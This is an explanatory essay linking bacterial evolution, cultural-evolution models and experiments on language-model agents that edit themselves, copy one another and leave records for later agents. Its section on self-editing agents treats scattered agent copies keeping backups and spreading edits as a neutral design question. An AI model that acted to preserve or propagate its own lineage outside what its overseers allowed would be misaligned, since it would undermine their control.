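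The researchers first took this for contamination. In January 2003 they noticed that the flask was unusually cloudy and threw the population away. In March they restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests then confirmed that the citrate users descended from the original strain.

So only the researchers used the freezer as an archive, and they used it to undo a mistake. The first bacteria that could use citrate had appeared before the restart.

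### Replaying evolution from the freezer

Citrate use might have depended on one very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it possible. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving cells from different generations and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, the ancestor should have produced citrate users as readily as its later descendants did.

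No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The replays used 270 clones in all, each grown from a single cell. Thirteen of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced citrate users.

This is close to the test needed for cumulative improvement, because the later cells depended on earlier changes and the original strain had almost no chance of evolving citrate use without them. But the long wait was partly due to the conditions, since *E. coli* has evolved citrate use much sooner in experiments that selected for it directly.

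*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) then worked out much of the genetic history. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three lasting branches. In one branch, 8 of the 37 clones used in the replays produced citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the others. This suggests at least two helpful earlier mutations, one from before the split and one in the branch that produced citrate users most often.

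The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA containing the gene for a citrate transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell. Cells normally don't use that gene when oxygen is present. The duplication put a copy next to a DNA switch that is active in oxygen, so the cell began to make the transporter.

At first the new ability was very weak. Blount and colleagues built a strain with one copy of the new arrangement, and it took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate. In the long-term experiment, researchers transfer the cells to fresh liquid every 24 hours. The strain still had a 1% advantage over its parent, but a one-day test would not have detected its growth on citrate. Later cells carried more copies of the arrangement and used citrate well enough to take over.

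The researchers also put many copies of the arrangement into the ancestor and into one clone from each branch. All four grew on citrate, but only the clone from the most successful branch grew quickly and consistently. The earlier mutations had apparently made the transporter more useful. They had no known effect to screen for, so a curator would have had no obvious reason to save the cells that carried them.

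Timing may also have mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the bacteria had to keep their potential to evolve citrate use until competition eased. Adaptations other than citrate use have also depended on earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports that this happened often in *E. coli* that had run out of food.

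### How the bacteria keep their gains

A cell's genome contains the changes its lineage has kept, so every cell is a working backup of that lineage. Once a useful mutation is common, millions of cells carry it through each daily transfer, and losing any one of them hardly matters.

New mutations are much easier to lose. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) puts the chance that a new mutant with a small advantage escapes early extinction at roughly the size of that advantage. If the advantage is 1%, about 99 out of 100 such mutants disappear. A population of 500 million can withstand these losses because the same mutation is likely to turn up again. In a population of a thousand agents, a lost improvement would recur far less often.

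The bacteria also kept some variety. The three branches in the citrate population had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. Blount and colleagues suggest that the branches may have either kept gaining useful mutations, so that none displaced the others, or lived in slightly different ways.

In another of the twelve populations, two types of bacteria have coexisted since before generation 6,000. One type grows faster on glucose, while the other survives better after the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on the remains of dead cells of the first type. Each does better when it is rare, so neither easily eliminates the other.

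*Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes a case in which coexistence ended. Cells that couldn't use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before their lineage died out. The researchers could revive that lineage from the freezer, but the population had no way to get it back.

### The error threshold

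The citrate users later developed a fault in their DNA repair and accumulated mutations much faster. A population loses its best type if copying errors are too frequent. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this error threshold in 1971 as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate, according to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*.

In the simplest model, one best sequence produces σ times as many copies as any other. It has *L* characters, and each has a probability *u* of changing during copying. The share of perfect copies is then (1 − *u*)^*L*. If we ignore the rare errors that recreate the best sequence, it lasts only if

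$$\sigma(1-u)^L>1,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad L<\frac{\ln\sigma}{u}$$

With one copying error per thousand characters and a twofold reproductive advantage for the best sequence, selection can preserve a sequence of at most about 690 characters. A tenfold advantage raises this limit only to about 2,300. In longer sequences, copying errors spoil the best version faster than selection can spread it. Increasing the population barely helps, because the limit exists even in an infinite population.

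The model also assumes, unrealistically, that every mutant can reproduce. Researchers have disagreed about how much the threshold depends on this assumption. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* argues that the threshold still exists when many mutants die.

In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) distinguish the error threshold from an extinction threshold. A population past the error threshold loses its best type but survives as a mixture of worse ones, while past the extinction threshold lethal mutations destroy the whole population. They also show that a population can have several error thresholds at different mutation rates, so as errors increase it might lose its most refined type first and simpler ones later.

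### Muller's ratchet

A population below the error threshold can still lose its best type by chance. In a small asexual population, all the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may die or have only offspring with more of them. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* explains that the lost type cannot return without reverse mutations or an exchange of genes. The next-best type is then the best, and the population can lose it in the same way, a process called Muller's ratchet.

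The risk depends on how many individuals belong to the best type. Suppose each offspring gains an average of *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction δ. In a standard model where mutation and selection balance, the expected number of individuals without harmful mutations is

$$n_0=Ne^{-U/\delta}$$

where *N* is the size of the population. With *U* = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, a population of 1,000 has only about seven such individuals, while a population of 500 million has more than three million. If each mutation did half as much harm, the smaller population would usually have none, because selection removes milder mutations more slowly. Small faults can therefore be more dangerous to the best type than large ones.

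Predicting the speed of the ratchet is harder. For a population of 1,000 asexual plants, *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* gives estimates from one loss every 32 generations to one every 3,570, depending on the model. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* applied such models to the Amazon molly, a fish that reproduces asexually, and found that under a range of realistic assumptions the species should already have died out. Since it still exists, either some of those assumptions are wrong or something is slowing the ratchet.

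An archive can stop the ratchet by restoring the best type after the population has lost it. One reliable backup would be enough, as long as someone or something could tell which version was best.

### How long it takes to cross a fitness valley

The patrol plans had to get worse before they could improve, and some of Avida's programs crossed such fitness valleys through harmful mutations. Weissman and colleagues calculated how long an asexual population takes to cross one. In their simplest case, the first mutation lowers fitness by δ, but together with a second it gives an advantage of *s*. The two mutations occur at rates μ₀ and μ₁, respectively.

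Most first mutants leave no lasting descendants. Occasionally, their descendants survive long enough for one of them to gain the second mutation and spread. The chance that a given first mutant leads to this outcome is approximately

$$p=\frac{-\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\mu_1 s}}{2}\approx\begin{cases}\sqrt{\mu_1 s} & \text{if }\delta\ll 2\sqrt{\mu_1 s}\\[4pt]\mu_1 s/\delta & \text{if }\delta\gg 2\sqrt{\mu_1 s}\end{cases}$$

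About *N*μ₀ first mutants appear in each generation, so the expected wait is roughly

$$\tau\approx\frac{1}{N\mu_0 p}$$

This formula applies when first mutants are rare but the population is too large for them to take over by chance. The table uses a population of 100,000, mutation rates of one in a million and a final advantage of 1%.

| Cost of the first mutation | Chance that a first mutant succeeds | Expected wait in generations |
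|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 100 million |

A few lucky lineages account for most of the successes in the first row. A lineage with a harmless mutation has roughly a 1 in *T* chance of lasting *T* generations. If it does, it typically grows to about *T* members, which gives about *T*² opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a double mutant that spreads. Success becomes likely once *T* reaches about 10,000, and about one first mutant in 10,000 starts a lineage that lasts that long. If the first mutation instead reduces fitness by 1%, lineages rarely grow beyond about 100 members, so they have far fewer opportunities.

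Waiting for both mutations to appear together in one individual would take about a billion generations. Crossing even the deepest valley in the table is ten times faster.

A smaller population can sometimes cross sooner. In a population of only 100, chance can carry the first mutation to every individual even if it lowers fitness by 1%. Weissman and colleagues' formula for this case gives a wait of about 2.2 million generations, compared with 10 million for the larger population. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found that splitting a population into groups can significantly speed up crossing, but only if the groups are small enough for chance to carry the first mutation through a whole group.

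A machine that runs a single agent is an extreme case of a small population, because each edit it keeps immediately changes the whole population. It can easily accept edits that make it worse but could lead to a better version later. Without a test, though, it may keep getting worse.

A population may not need to cross a valley if some other change helps immediately. Ochs and Desai (2015) compared these two routes in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* and found that the chance of crossing the valley does not consistently rise or fall as the population grows.

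### Survival odds for agents that edit themselves

Suppose an agent edits its code once per generation and overwrites the old version each time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run without an archive, 32.5% of the edited agents could still edit code. At that rate, the chance that five edits in a row all leave a working agent is

$$0.325^5\approx0.0036$$

or about 0.4%. Of a thousand copies, about four would still work after five edits. After ten edits, there would be only a 1.3% chance that even one was left.

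A parent could improve its lineage's odds of surviving by making several edited children before it disappears. If it makes *m* children, 0.325*m* of them will work on average. The lineage can last indefinitely only if that average is greater than one, so each parent needs more than about 3.1 children.

Four children per parent give an average of 1.3 working children, but a lineage that starts with one agent can still fail early. For it to die out, each of the four children must either fail or start a lineage that dies out itself. The probability *x* of this happening therefore satisfies

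$$x=(0.675+0.325x)^4$$

which gives about 47%. A thousand such lineages would almost certainly include some that survived.

The result is very different if the parent survives unchanged. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* draws a similar contrast between bacteria and self-copying RNA molecules. When a bacterium divides, two daughters replace it. An RNA molecule remains after making a copy, so the model does not have the same extinction threshold.

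An agent that writes its edits to a separate folder and keeps running until the new version works is its own backup, so a failed edit would not end the lineage. It would need about 15 attempts on average to make five working edits (5 ÷ 0.325).

A lineage can survive without improving, however. In that run, a child that worked but was slightly worse could replace its parent, so the lineage could lose its best version, much as a population loses its fittest members in Muller's ratchet.

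These calculations are only illustrative. The 32.5% comes from 80 edits in one experiment, so sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 22% to 43%. Across that range, the chance of five working edits in a row would be between 0.05% and 1.4%. If 90% of edits worked, the chance would be 59%, and if 99% worked, it would be 95%. The calculations also assume that edits are independent, although a good edit may make later ones safer and a bad one may make them riskier.

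### Where the comparison with bacteria weakens

A computer can copy a file exactly, and an agent can check the copy against the original. Unlike a bacterium, an agent can therefore make many unchanged copies of itself and experiment on only a few. Long programs also avoid the buildup of copying errors that makes long genomes harder to preserve. The error threshold therefore mainly limits how often agents can edit themselves without keeping an intact copy.

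Edits can also be deliberate. Mutations occur without regard to what a cell needs, but an agent can read an error message, plan a change and test it before installing it. It can also make two dependent changes together. For example, if an agent switches its notes to a new format, changing only the code that writes them would break the code that reads them, but one edit can change both. In bacteria, when the first of two mutations is harmful without the second, the pair might arise only if a lineage happens to survive with the first long enough to acquire the second.

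Planning helps less when nobody knows which change will matter later. The mutations that prepared the bacteria to use citrate had no obvious connection to citrate when they arose. The 32.5% figure already comes from deliberate edits by a language model.

Agents with identical code can also behave differently from one run to the next. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* reports that similar variation among organisms with the same genes can speed up valley crossing. It is unclear whether this would help agents, because the same variation makes it harder for them to tell a good edit from a lucky result.

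Agents can also borrow code from one another, whereas the bacteria in Lenski's experiment could not exchange genes. In the plant model, recombination (the mixing of genes from different individuals) at a steady rate of 6% restored the best type within one generation cycle.

Too much exchange can slow improvement. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a little recombination can make crossing a fitness valley up to several orders of magnitude faster, while a lot makes it slower. Recombination can bring two useful mutations together, but it can also separate them. Agents could have the same problem if they borrowed half of a change that works only as a whole.

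Outside the laboratory, some *E. coli* have gained the ability to use citrate by acquiring genes from other cells. Blount describes citrate-using strains from farm animals and medical samples, all of which carried foreign transporter genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass between cells. The isolated laboratory population took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability from its own genes.

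## How contact between groups affects cumulative innovation

Bacteria in Lenski's flasks pass mutations only to their descendants, but people can learn a skill from anyone they meet. Small societies without writing had no central archive, yet they built up tools that no one could have invented alone. Researchers of cultural change ask how many people must be in contact for skills to last, and whether there can be too much contact. The same questions apply to a thousand scattered copies of an agent, which might learn from one another often, rarely or never.

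### Henrich's model of lost skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that isolation could explain the difference, because it left the islanders with fewer people to learn from.

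In his model, *N* people learn a skill, and each tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next round of learners copies the best of them. In each round, the average skill changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=-a+b\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

- *a* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
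- *b* measures how much the copies vary. Variation helps, because without it no learner would ever overtake the best person.
- ln *N* reflects the fact that the best person in a large group is further ahead of the average than the best in a small one. The advantage grows slowly, since doubling the group adds only about 0.69*b*.
- 0.577 is Euler's constant. It appears because Henrich used a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, whose average lies 0.577*b* above its peak.

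The best of *N* people is about *b* ln *N* above the average, and the average copy of that person falls short by *a* − 0.577*b*. Skill therefore rises only if

$$N>e^{a/b-0.577}$$

If *a*/*b* is 7, the group needs about 616 learners to avoid decline. Slightly harder skills need far more:

| Difficulty of the skill (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed to avoid decline |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 83 |
| 7 | About 616 |
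| 8 | About 1,670 |
| 9 | About 4,550 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had roughly 800 learners per skill. With that many learners, a skill would slowly improve if the ratio of average copying loss to variation among learners were 7, and decay if it were 8. This matches his reading of the archaeological record, in which stone tools became finer while bone tools disappeared. Someone might reinvent a lost skill, but it would decay again.

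*N* counts everyone who learns from one another, so it can be much larger than a single community. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar cold maritime climate, but they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north and had bows, nets and barbed spears. Splitting a population into isolated groups lowers *N*. With a ratio of 7, a thousand learners in contact gain about 0.5*b* in each round, while each of twenty isolated groups of 50 loses about 2.5*b*.

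Henrich's model doesn't fit software exactly. When an agent copies another's file unchanged, *a* and *b* are both zero, so copying causes no losses or improvements and all gains must come from edits. The model fits better when an agent has to rebuild another's technique in code that has diverged, because it may get the technique partly wrong. The model also assumes that learners know who is best, but scattered copies of an agent might not know which copy is best.

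### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the archaeological evidence does not show the loss Henrich set out to explain. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which all take more skill and so should have disappeared first in Henrich's model.

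Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that people in small societies copy the best performer, since many studies find that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where everyone learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, population size made no consistent difference to skill. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools.

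Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the negative studies wrongly used census figures for groups in close contact with their neighbours, when the theory concerns everyone who shares information. They also argued that people learn first from their parents and later from more successful people. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

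Henrich's original paper had already covered this mixture. If learners copy the best person a share *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill is multiplied by *p*. Change becomes slower, but the threshold stays the same unless *p* is zero, in which case average skill does not change. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people in such societies ever pick out and copy someone better than their parents.

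The reply did not answer the objection about bone points. Its appendix left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and called Tasmania one example among many. The critics responded with another letter, *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), whose subtitle calls the Tasmanian effect a red herring. Tasmania is weak evidence for the model, but the model's mathematics does not depend on it. Vaesen's earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), found that the population effect also appears when skill follows an ordinary bell curve, although the risk of loss is somewhat lower.

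The case where *p* is zero matters most for agents. A copy that inherits only from its own earlier versions doesn't benefit from the other 999, however much they improve.

Seeing more examples does not always help either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after looking at earlier ones. Flight distances increased over successive generations when each person saw one plane, but not when they saw two or four, even though the larger sets included better planes. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra planes had overloaded participants' memory.

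### Why full contact can trap a group

In Henrich's model there is one skill and one direction of improvement. More contact can do harm when there are several directions and the best solution combines them. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The game worked as follows:

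1. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. Two of these produced a new ingredient, either A1 or B1.
2. A1 opened a path to A2 and then A3, while B1 opened a path to B2 and then B3. Each new ingredient made higher scores possible.
3. To go further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

In twelve of the groups, every player saw the remedies of all five others after each attempt. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned.

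| Ingredients discovered | Groups in full contact | Groups of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that discovered both ingredients went on to combine them. If contact made no difference, a gap of seven groups to none would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments.

Full contact led everyone down one path because copying raised a player's score immediately. Once a player found A1, the others could see the recipe and the higher score. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70% of cases. By the time the group had A2, a first step along the B path scored less than what everyone already had, so nobody had reason to take it. The score had become deceptive, like distance from the goal in Lehman and Stanley's maze. These groups were ahead early on, but they stopped improving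 after only 35 attempts on average.

Separating groups into pairs did not guarantee variety. In three of the five paired groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path. If each pair picks a path at random, this should happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs switched to the better one after a visit.

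Derex and Boyd had designed the remedy game to reward combination, and other tasks can favour full contact. They discuss an earlier study by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups were more successful at finding the highest-scoring point on a map. Players could jump to any point at any time, so a group stuck in one area could always try another. The remedy game also made copying easy. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups would lose more of what they knew, so Derex and Boyd expected an intermediate level of contact to work best. A later paper, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), also concluded that cultural accumulation is greatest when a population is moderately fragmented.

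### Learning agents that share their experience

*Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to machine learning with a system called SAPIENS. Ten neural networks learned by trial and error to combine elements into new ones. Each network stored its past attempts, learned from them and sometimes sent random samples of them to its neighbours. This store resembles a local archive, but it holds experiences instead of old versions of the agent.

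The researchers compared several patterns of contact. In one, every agent shared with every other. In another, the agents formed a ring. A "small-world" network had close clusters joined by a few long links. A changing network consisted of pairs whose members sometimes visited other pairs.

One task had two paths that agents had to combine partway along, as in the remedy game. At least one agent found the best solution in 65% of runs with changing pairs, 30% with the small-world network, 20% with the ring and 0% with full contact. However, agents that shared nothing did not do significantly worse than the changing pairs. This is good evidence that full contact did harm, but it does not establish that occasional contact was better than none.

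The evidence for contact is clearer in a task with ten paths, only one of which led to the best result. Agents in changing pairs did better than those in every other arrangement, including agents that worked alone. When there was only one path, sharing brought no clear benefit.

Nisioti and colleagues also found that, in the single-path task, full contact gave each agent the most varied stored experience but the group as a whole the least varied, because the agents had all stored much the same things. Increasing the group size improved results with partial contact but worsened them with full contact, so a population of a thousand may also do badly with full contact. Sharing whole archives did not reduce variety among Hart and colleagues' robots, possibly because their grids had a separate place for each kind of behaviour.

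### Language models that combine items

In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) used copies of one language model, so their experiment is closer to the case of scattered agents. Six copies played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items such as fire and water to make new ones such as steam. The game has 720 items, and some require two separate chains of discoveries. Wool, for example, needs scissors and a sheep. Each copy's prompt showed what its neighbours had tried.

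Playing alone without a set target, the language model explored no better than a program that chose combinations at random. In a group, it was often slow to make an item that a neighbour had already made. Groups with changing contact beat fully connected groups, and groups beat single models, but only when the researchers assumed that every model copied its neighbours perfectly. *TerraLingua* cites the finding that language-model groups innovate most with partial contact but leaves out the assumption of perfect copying. Newer models may explore and copy better than those available in 2024.

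*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) uses the same game to study rules for sharing that can change during a task. The rules are programs that respond to the group's current state. The paper counts an item as discovered if any one agent has found it, so the group's total can rise without any single agent becoming more capable. The same is true of the combined scores in Yan and colleagues' coding experiments.

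In a 2026 experiment, isolation and very frequent contact both held back Cicala and colleagues' self-copying programs, which supports the human results. But in another experiment that year, Yan and colleagues' coding agents gained from access to the whole population's records.

The difference is probably that Yan and colleagues' system had an archive, which kept older agents even when a new one learned from everyone else. In the remedy game, a path disappeared once every player had left it. Limited contact can therefore partly replace an archive by protecting variety, and populations without an archive need it more.

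### The range between too little and too much contact

Too much contact between groups eliminates variety, because each discovery spreads before other groups have found anything different. According to Derex and Boyd, separation helps only if discoveries spread between groups more slowly than groups make them. With too little contact, a group loses its discoveries before anyone else learns them, so discoveries must also spread faster than groups lose them.

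Suppose a group of agents makes a useful discovery every 10 days on average and loses each one after an average of 100 days. If discoveries, losses and contacts all happen at random times, the chances are:

| Average time between contacts | Group makes its own discovery before the next contact | Discovery reaches another group before it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9% | 99% |
| 30 days | 75% | 77% |
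| 300 days | 97% | 25% |

If both outcomes are needed, a simple measure of success is the product of the two chances. It is highest when the time between contacts is the geometric mean of the other two times:

$$\sqrt{10\times100}\approx 32\text{ days}$$

The interval between contacts doesn't have to be exact, since anything from about 4 to 230 days gives at least half of the maximum. Better storage also reduces the need for contact. If discoveries lasted 1,000 days, the best interval would be 100 days.

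These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the number of learners in each group. It also assumes that different groups make different discoveries.

### Would scattered copies end up in that range?

Human groups often had a useful amount of contact without anyone planning it, because distance and language kept them partly apart. Since the useful range can be wide, a population of agents might also reach it without planning. But the experiments offer little direct evidence that this would happen, because researchers decided who met whom and how often. In SAPIENS, the results for changing pairs depended on how often agents visited other pairs and how long they stayed.

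Distance limits contact much less for software. An ordinary decision about how to install the agents could leave copies with no contact, because they have no way to find one another, or with almost full contact, because they all read the same public code collection. That collection could also serve as a shared archive.

Discoveries would spread more slowly when machines go offline, when agents reject code from unfamiliar agents, or when a change that works in one copy doesn't fit another whose code has diverged. Divergence could protect variety by making code harder to share between copies. It would also make copying less accurate, which raises *a* in Henrich's model and so increases the number of learners needed.

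Copies of one base model may also make the same choices even when isolated. If ten groups each chose at random between two paths, the chance that all would pick the same one would be 0.2%. If each group had a 95% chance of picking one particular path, the chance that all ten would pick it would rise to about 60%. The isolated groups would then be similar unless their users gave them different kinds of work.

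Nothing described here would return contact between groups to a useful level. A copy gains immediately by adopting the best solution it can see, while the resulting loss of variety affects the whole population later. Boumaza's robots preferred unfamiliar programs only because he gave them that rule. Rare contact would do less damage if copies left written records, because others could learn from a discovery after the copy that made it had stopped running.

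## Language-model agents that leave records for later agents

Agents can keep written records without a curator, because a shared folder or public website stores whatever anyone puts there. That includes mistakes, duplicates and spam, so later agents benefit only if they can find the useful records and recognize that they are useful.

### A world where texts outlive their writers

*TerraLingua*, a March 2026 study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, put agents in a simulated world where they could leave such records. Each run started with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. They all used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which did not learn during the runs. At every step:

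1. An agent sees the cells around it, its energy and remaining lifetime, any messages from nearby agents, and a short note it wrote to itself one step earlier.
2. It chooses one action, such as moving, giving or taking energy, reproducing, or writing a text.
3. It loses one unit of energy, which it can replace by stepping onto food.

An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. Its texts can stay on the grid afterward. The agent that writes a text sets how long it lasts, which can be forever, and any agent that reaches the text can read, edit, move or destroy it.

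No program scores the texts or decides which ones to keep. After a run, a separate language model called the "AI Anthropologist" reads the logs and works out which texts drew on earlier ones, but it has no effect on the agents.

The agents wrote lists of food locations, plans for dividing up the map, and survival guides compiled from earlier guides. In one run, agents wrote orders for everyone to report to a command hub, and replies calling for independence.

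### When agents could not read the texts

The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run. The table shows averages for five of the conditions. The last column gives the length of the longest lineage of texts, each drawing on the one before.

| Condition | Steps survived | Texts per agent | Longest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 175 |
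| Texts unreadable once written | 2,251 | 3.3 | 51 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 | 200 |
| No encouragement to explore or set goals | 1,590 | 2.3 | 152 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 | 102 |

In the second row, which matters most here, agents could still send messages, but none could see a text after its writer had finished it. Being able to read finished texts clearly changed how the agents behaved. Without that ability, their lineages were much shorter, they took energy from one another far more often, and they split into more and looser groups.

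But they did not help the populations survive. Populations with unreadable texts lasted about a third longer than standard ones. *TerraLingua* suggests that these agents had less to think about at each step.

In another condition, writing a text used 10 units of energy, a fifth of what an agent started with. The share of texts that the observing model rated as highly novel rose from 0.21% to 0.98%, but the texts became simpler on average. The energy requirement may just have discouraged routine messages, which would raise the share of novel texts without adding any new ideas.

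No condition changed how long texts lasted. The experiment therefore compares readable texts with unreadable ones, and does not measure how much would be lost if records disappeared after a few generations.

### Improvement or elaboration?

*TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative culture can arise among language-model agents, based on the novelty, complexity and ancestry of their texts. These measures show that agents elaborated on earlier texts, but not that later agents could do anything earlier ones could not.

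The complexity score combines rare vocabulary, nested grammar, how unpredictable a text is, and how large it remains after compression. A long, muddled text could score well on all four. Agents that the researchers told to be creative had the highest average score, but their populations died out after an average of 108 steps, barely more than one lifetime, so complex texts evidently did not need many generations to develop.

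The novelty scores are judgements by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which compared each new text with all the earlier ones and rated it from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged five ratings for each text. Most texts scored zero, and a high score didn't mean that a text would help another agent find food. A greeting written at the very start of a run scored 5, and a dying agent's farewell scored 4.2, though neither would have helped in this way.

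The lineages also depend on a model's judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which earlier texts had influenced each new one, counting both copied wording and direct references to an idea. It found lineages averaging 51 texts even when agents couldn't read any texts. Ideas may have spread through messages or the agents' own notes, but the model may also have linked some texts that were merely similar. A lineage of 175 texts is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The difference between 175 and 51 is better evidence, because the same model judged both conditions and links stayed sparse when agents couldn't read texts, whatever confidence threshold the researchers used.

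The researchers also compared the model's analyses with human assessments, but even perfect agreement about what influenced what would not show whether the agents improved. A more direct test would give one group of new agents an early survival guide and another group a late one, then compare how long they lived.

### Notes passed down a chain

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, ran a test of this kind with a measurable skill. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, they had to set two dials to match a pair of lamps and press buttons in the right order before time ran out. A short note could hold everything an agent needed. The weakest of the six models tested reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help, but in 95.8% when it received the rules in a note of at most 300 characters.

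Liu then compared a single agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next. The starting position changed every time, so agents could reuse the rules they had learned but not a route.

After eight agents, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four attempts. Later agents did better than one attempt would have allowed, which is fairly direct evidence of cumulative improvement through records. But all six models learned less in the chain than alone.

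Liu found out where the rest went by changing one thing at a time:

- When each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, the chain did as well as the single agent. Replacing the agent cost nothing.
- When the writer could read all the earlier records but still had to fit the note into 300 characters, the chain regained 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it had been largest.

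Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. Some rules become clear only after several attempts. A writer who sees only one attempt and the previous note may have too little evidence to spot them, and the note fills with guesses about what ended the game. Asking writers to record their evidence or to keep a list of confirmed facts made little difference.

Scattered copies of an agent would do better to save their raw logs as well as their conclusions, so that later agents could reread the logs. In Liu's games, though, the right record always reached the next agent, and no agent had a reason to write a false one.

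In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents invented languages, and some new agents learned a language they could not construct alone. *GlossoGen* describes this as a foundation for cumulative culture, which is reasonable because passing on one invention is only the first step towards improving it repeatedly.

### Picbreeder's shared store

In a large store, later agents also have to choose which records to build on. People made this choice themselves on Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images together from 2008 until about 2016. Each image came from a small neural network that turned the position of every point into a colour. A visitor started from a published image or from random ones, and the site showed altered versions. The visitor chose the most appealing and the site altered those, repeating the process until the visitor published a result for others to continue from.

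Picbreeder stored its images centrally, but visitors followed their own tastes rather than a central objective. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traced one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. The face is a good example of a stepping stone because nobody who wanted a car would have started with it. Earlier researchers had tried to evolve known Picbreeder images directly, by rewarding similarity to the finished picture, and failed.

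The visitors did much of what a curator does. They rated images, kept the collection varied through their different tastes, and went back to old images to use as parents for new ones. The site helped them find candidates by listing the top-rated, newest and most branched images.

### Vision-language models in place of the visitors

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human users with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. Ten agents worked in parallel on one shared archive, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each session had 20 rounds of selection and ended with one published image. Every set-up had six runs of 2,000 sessions.

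The table compares some of the results with the original human archive. Higher numbers are better in the first three columns. "Recognisable objects" measures how closely the images matched 1,824 names of everyday things, and "variety of content" is based on captions written by a model. The last column measures how evenly the family tree branched, so a low number means a few images had most of the descendants.

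| Who made the choices | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Variety of content | Balance of family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Models, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Models with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
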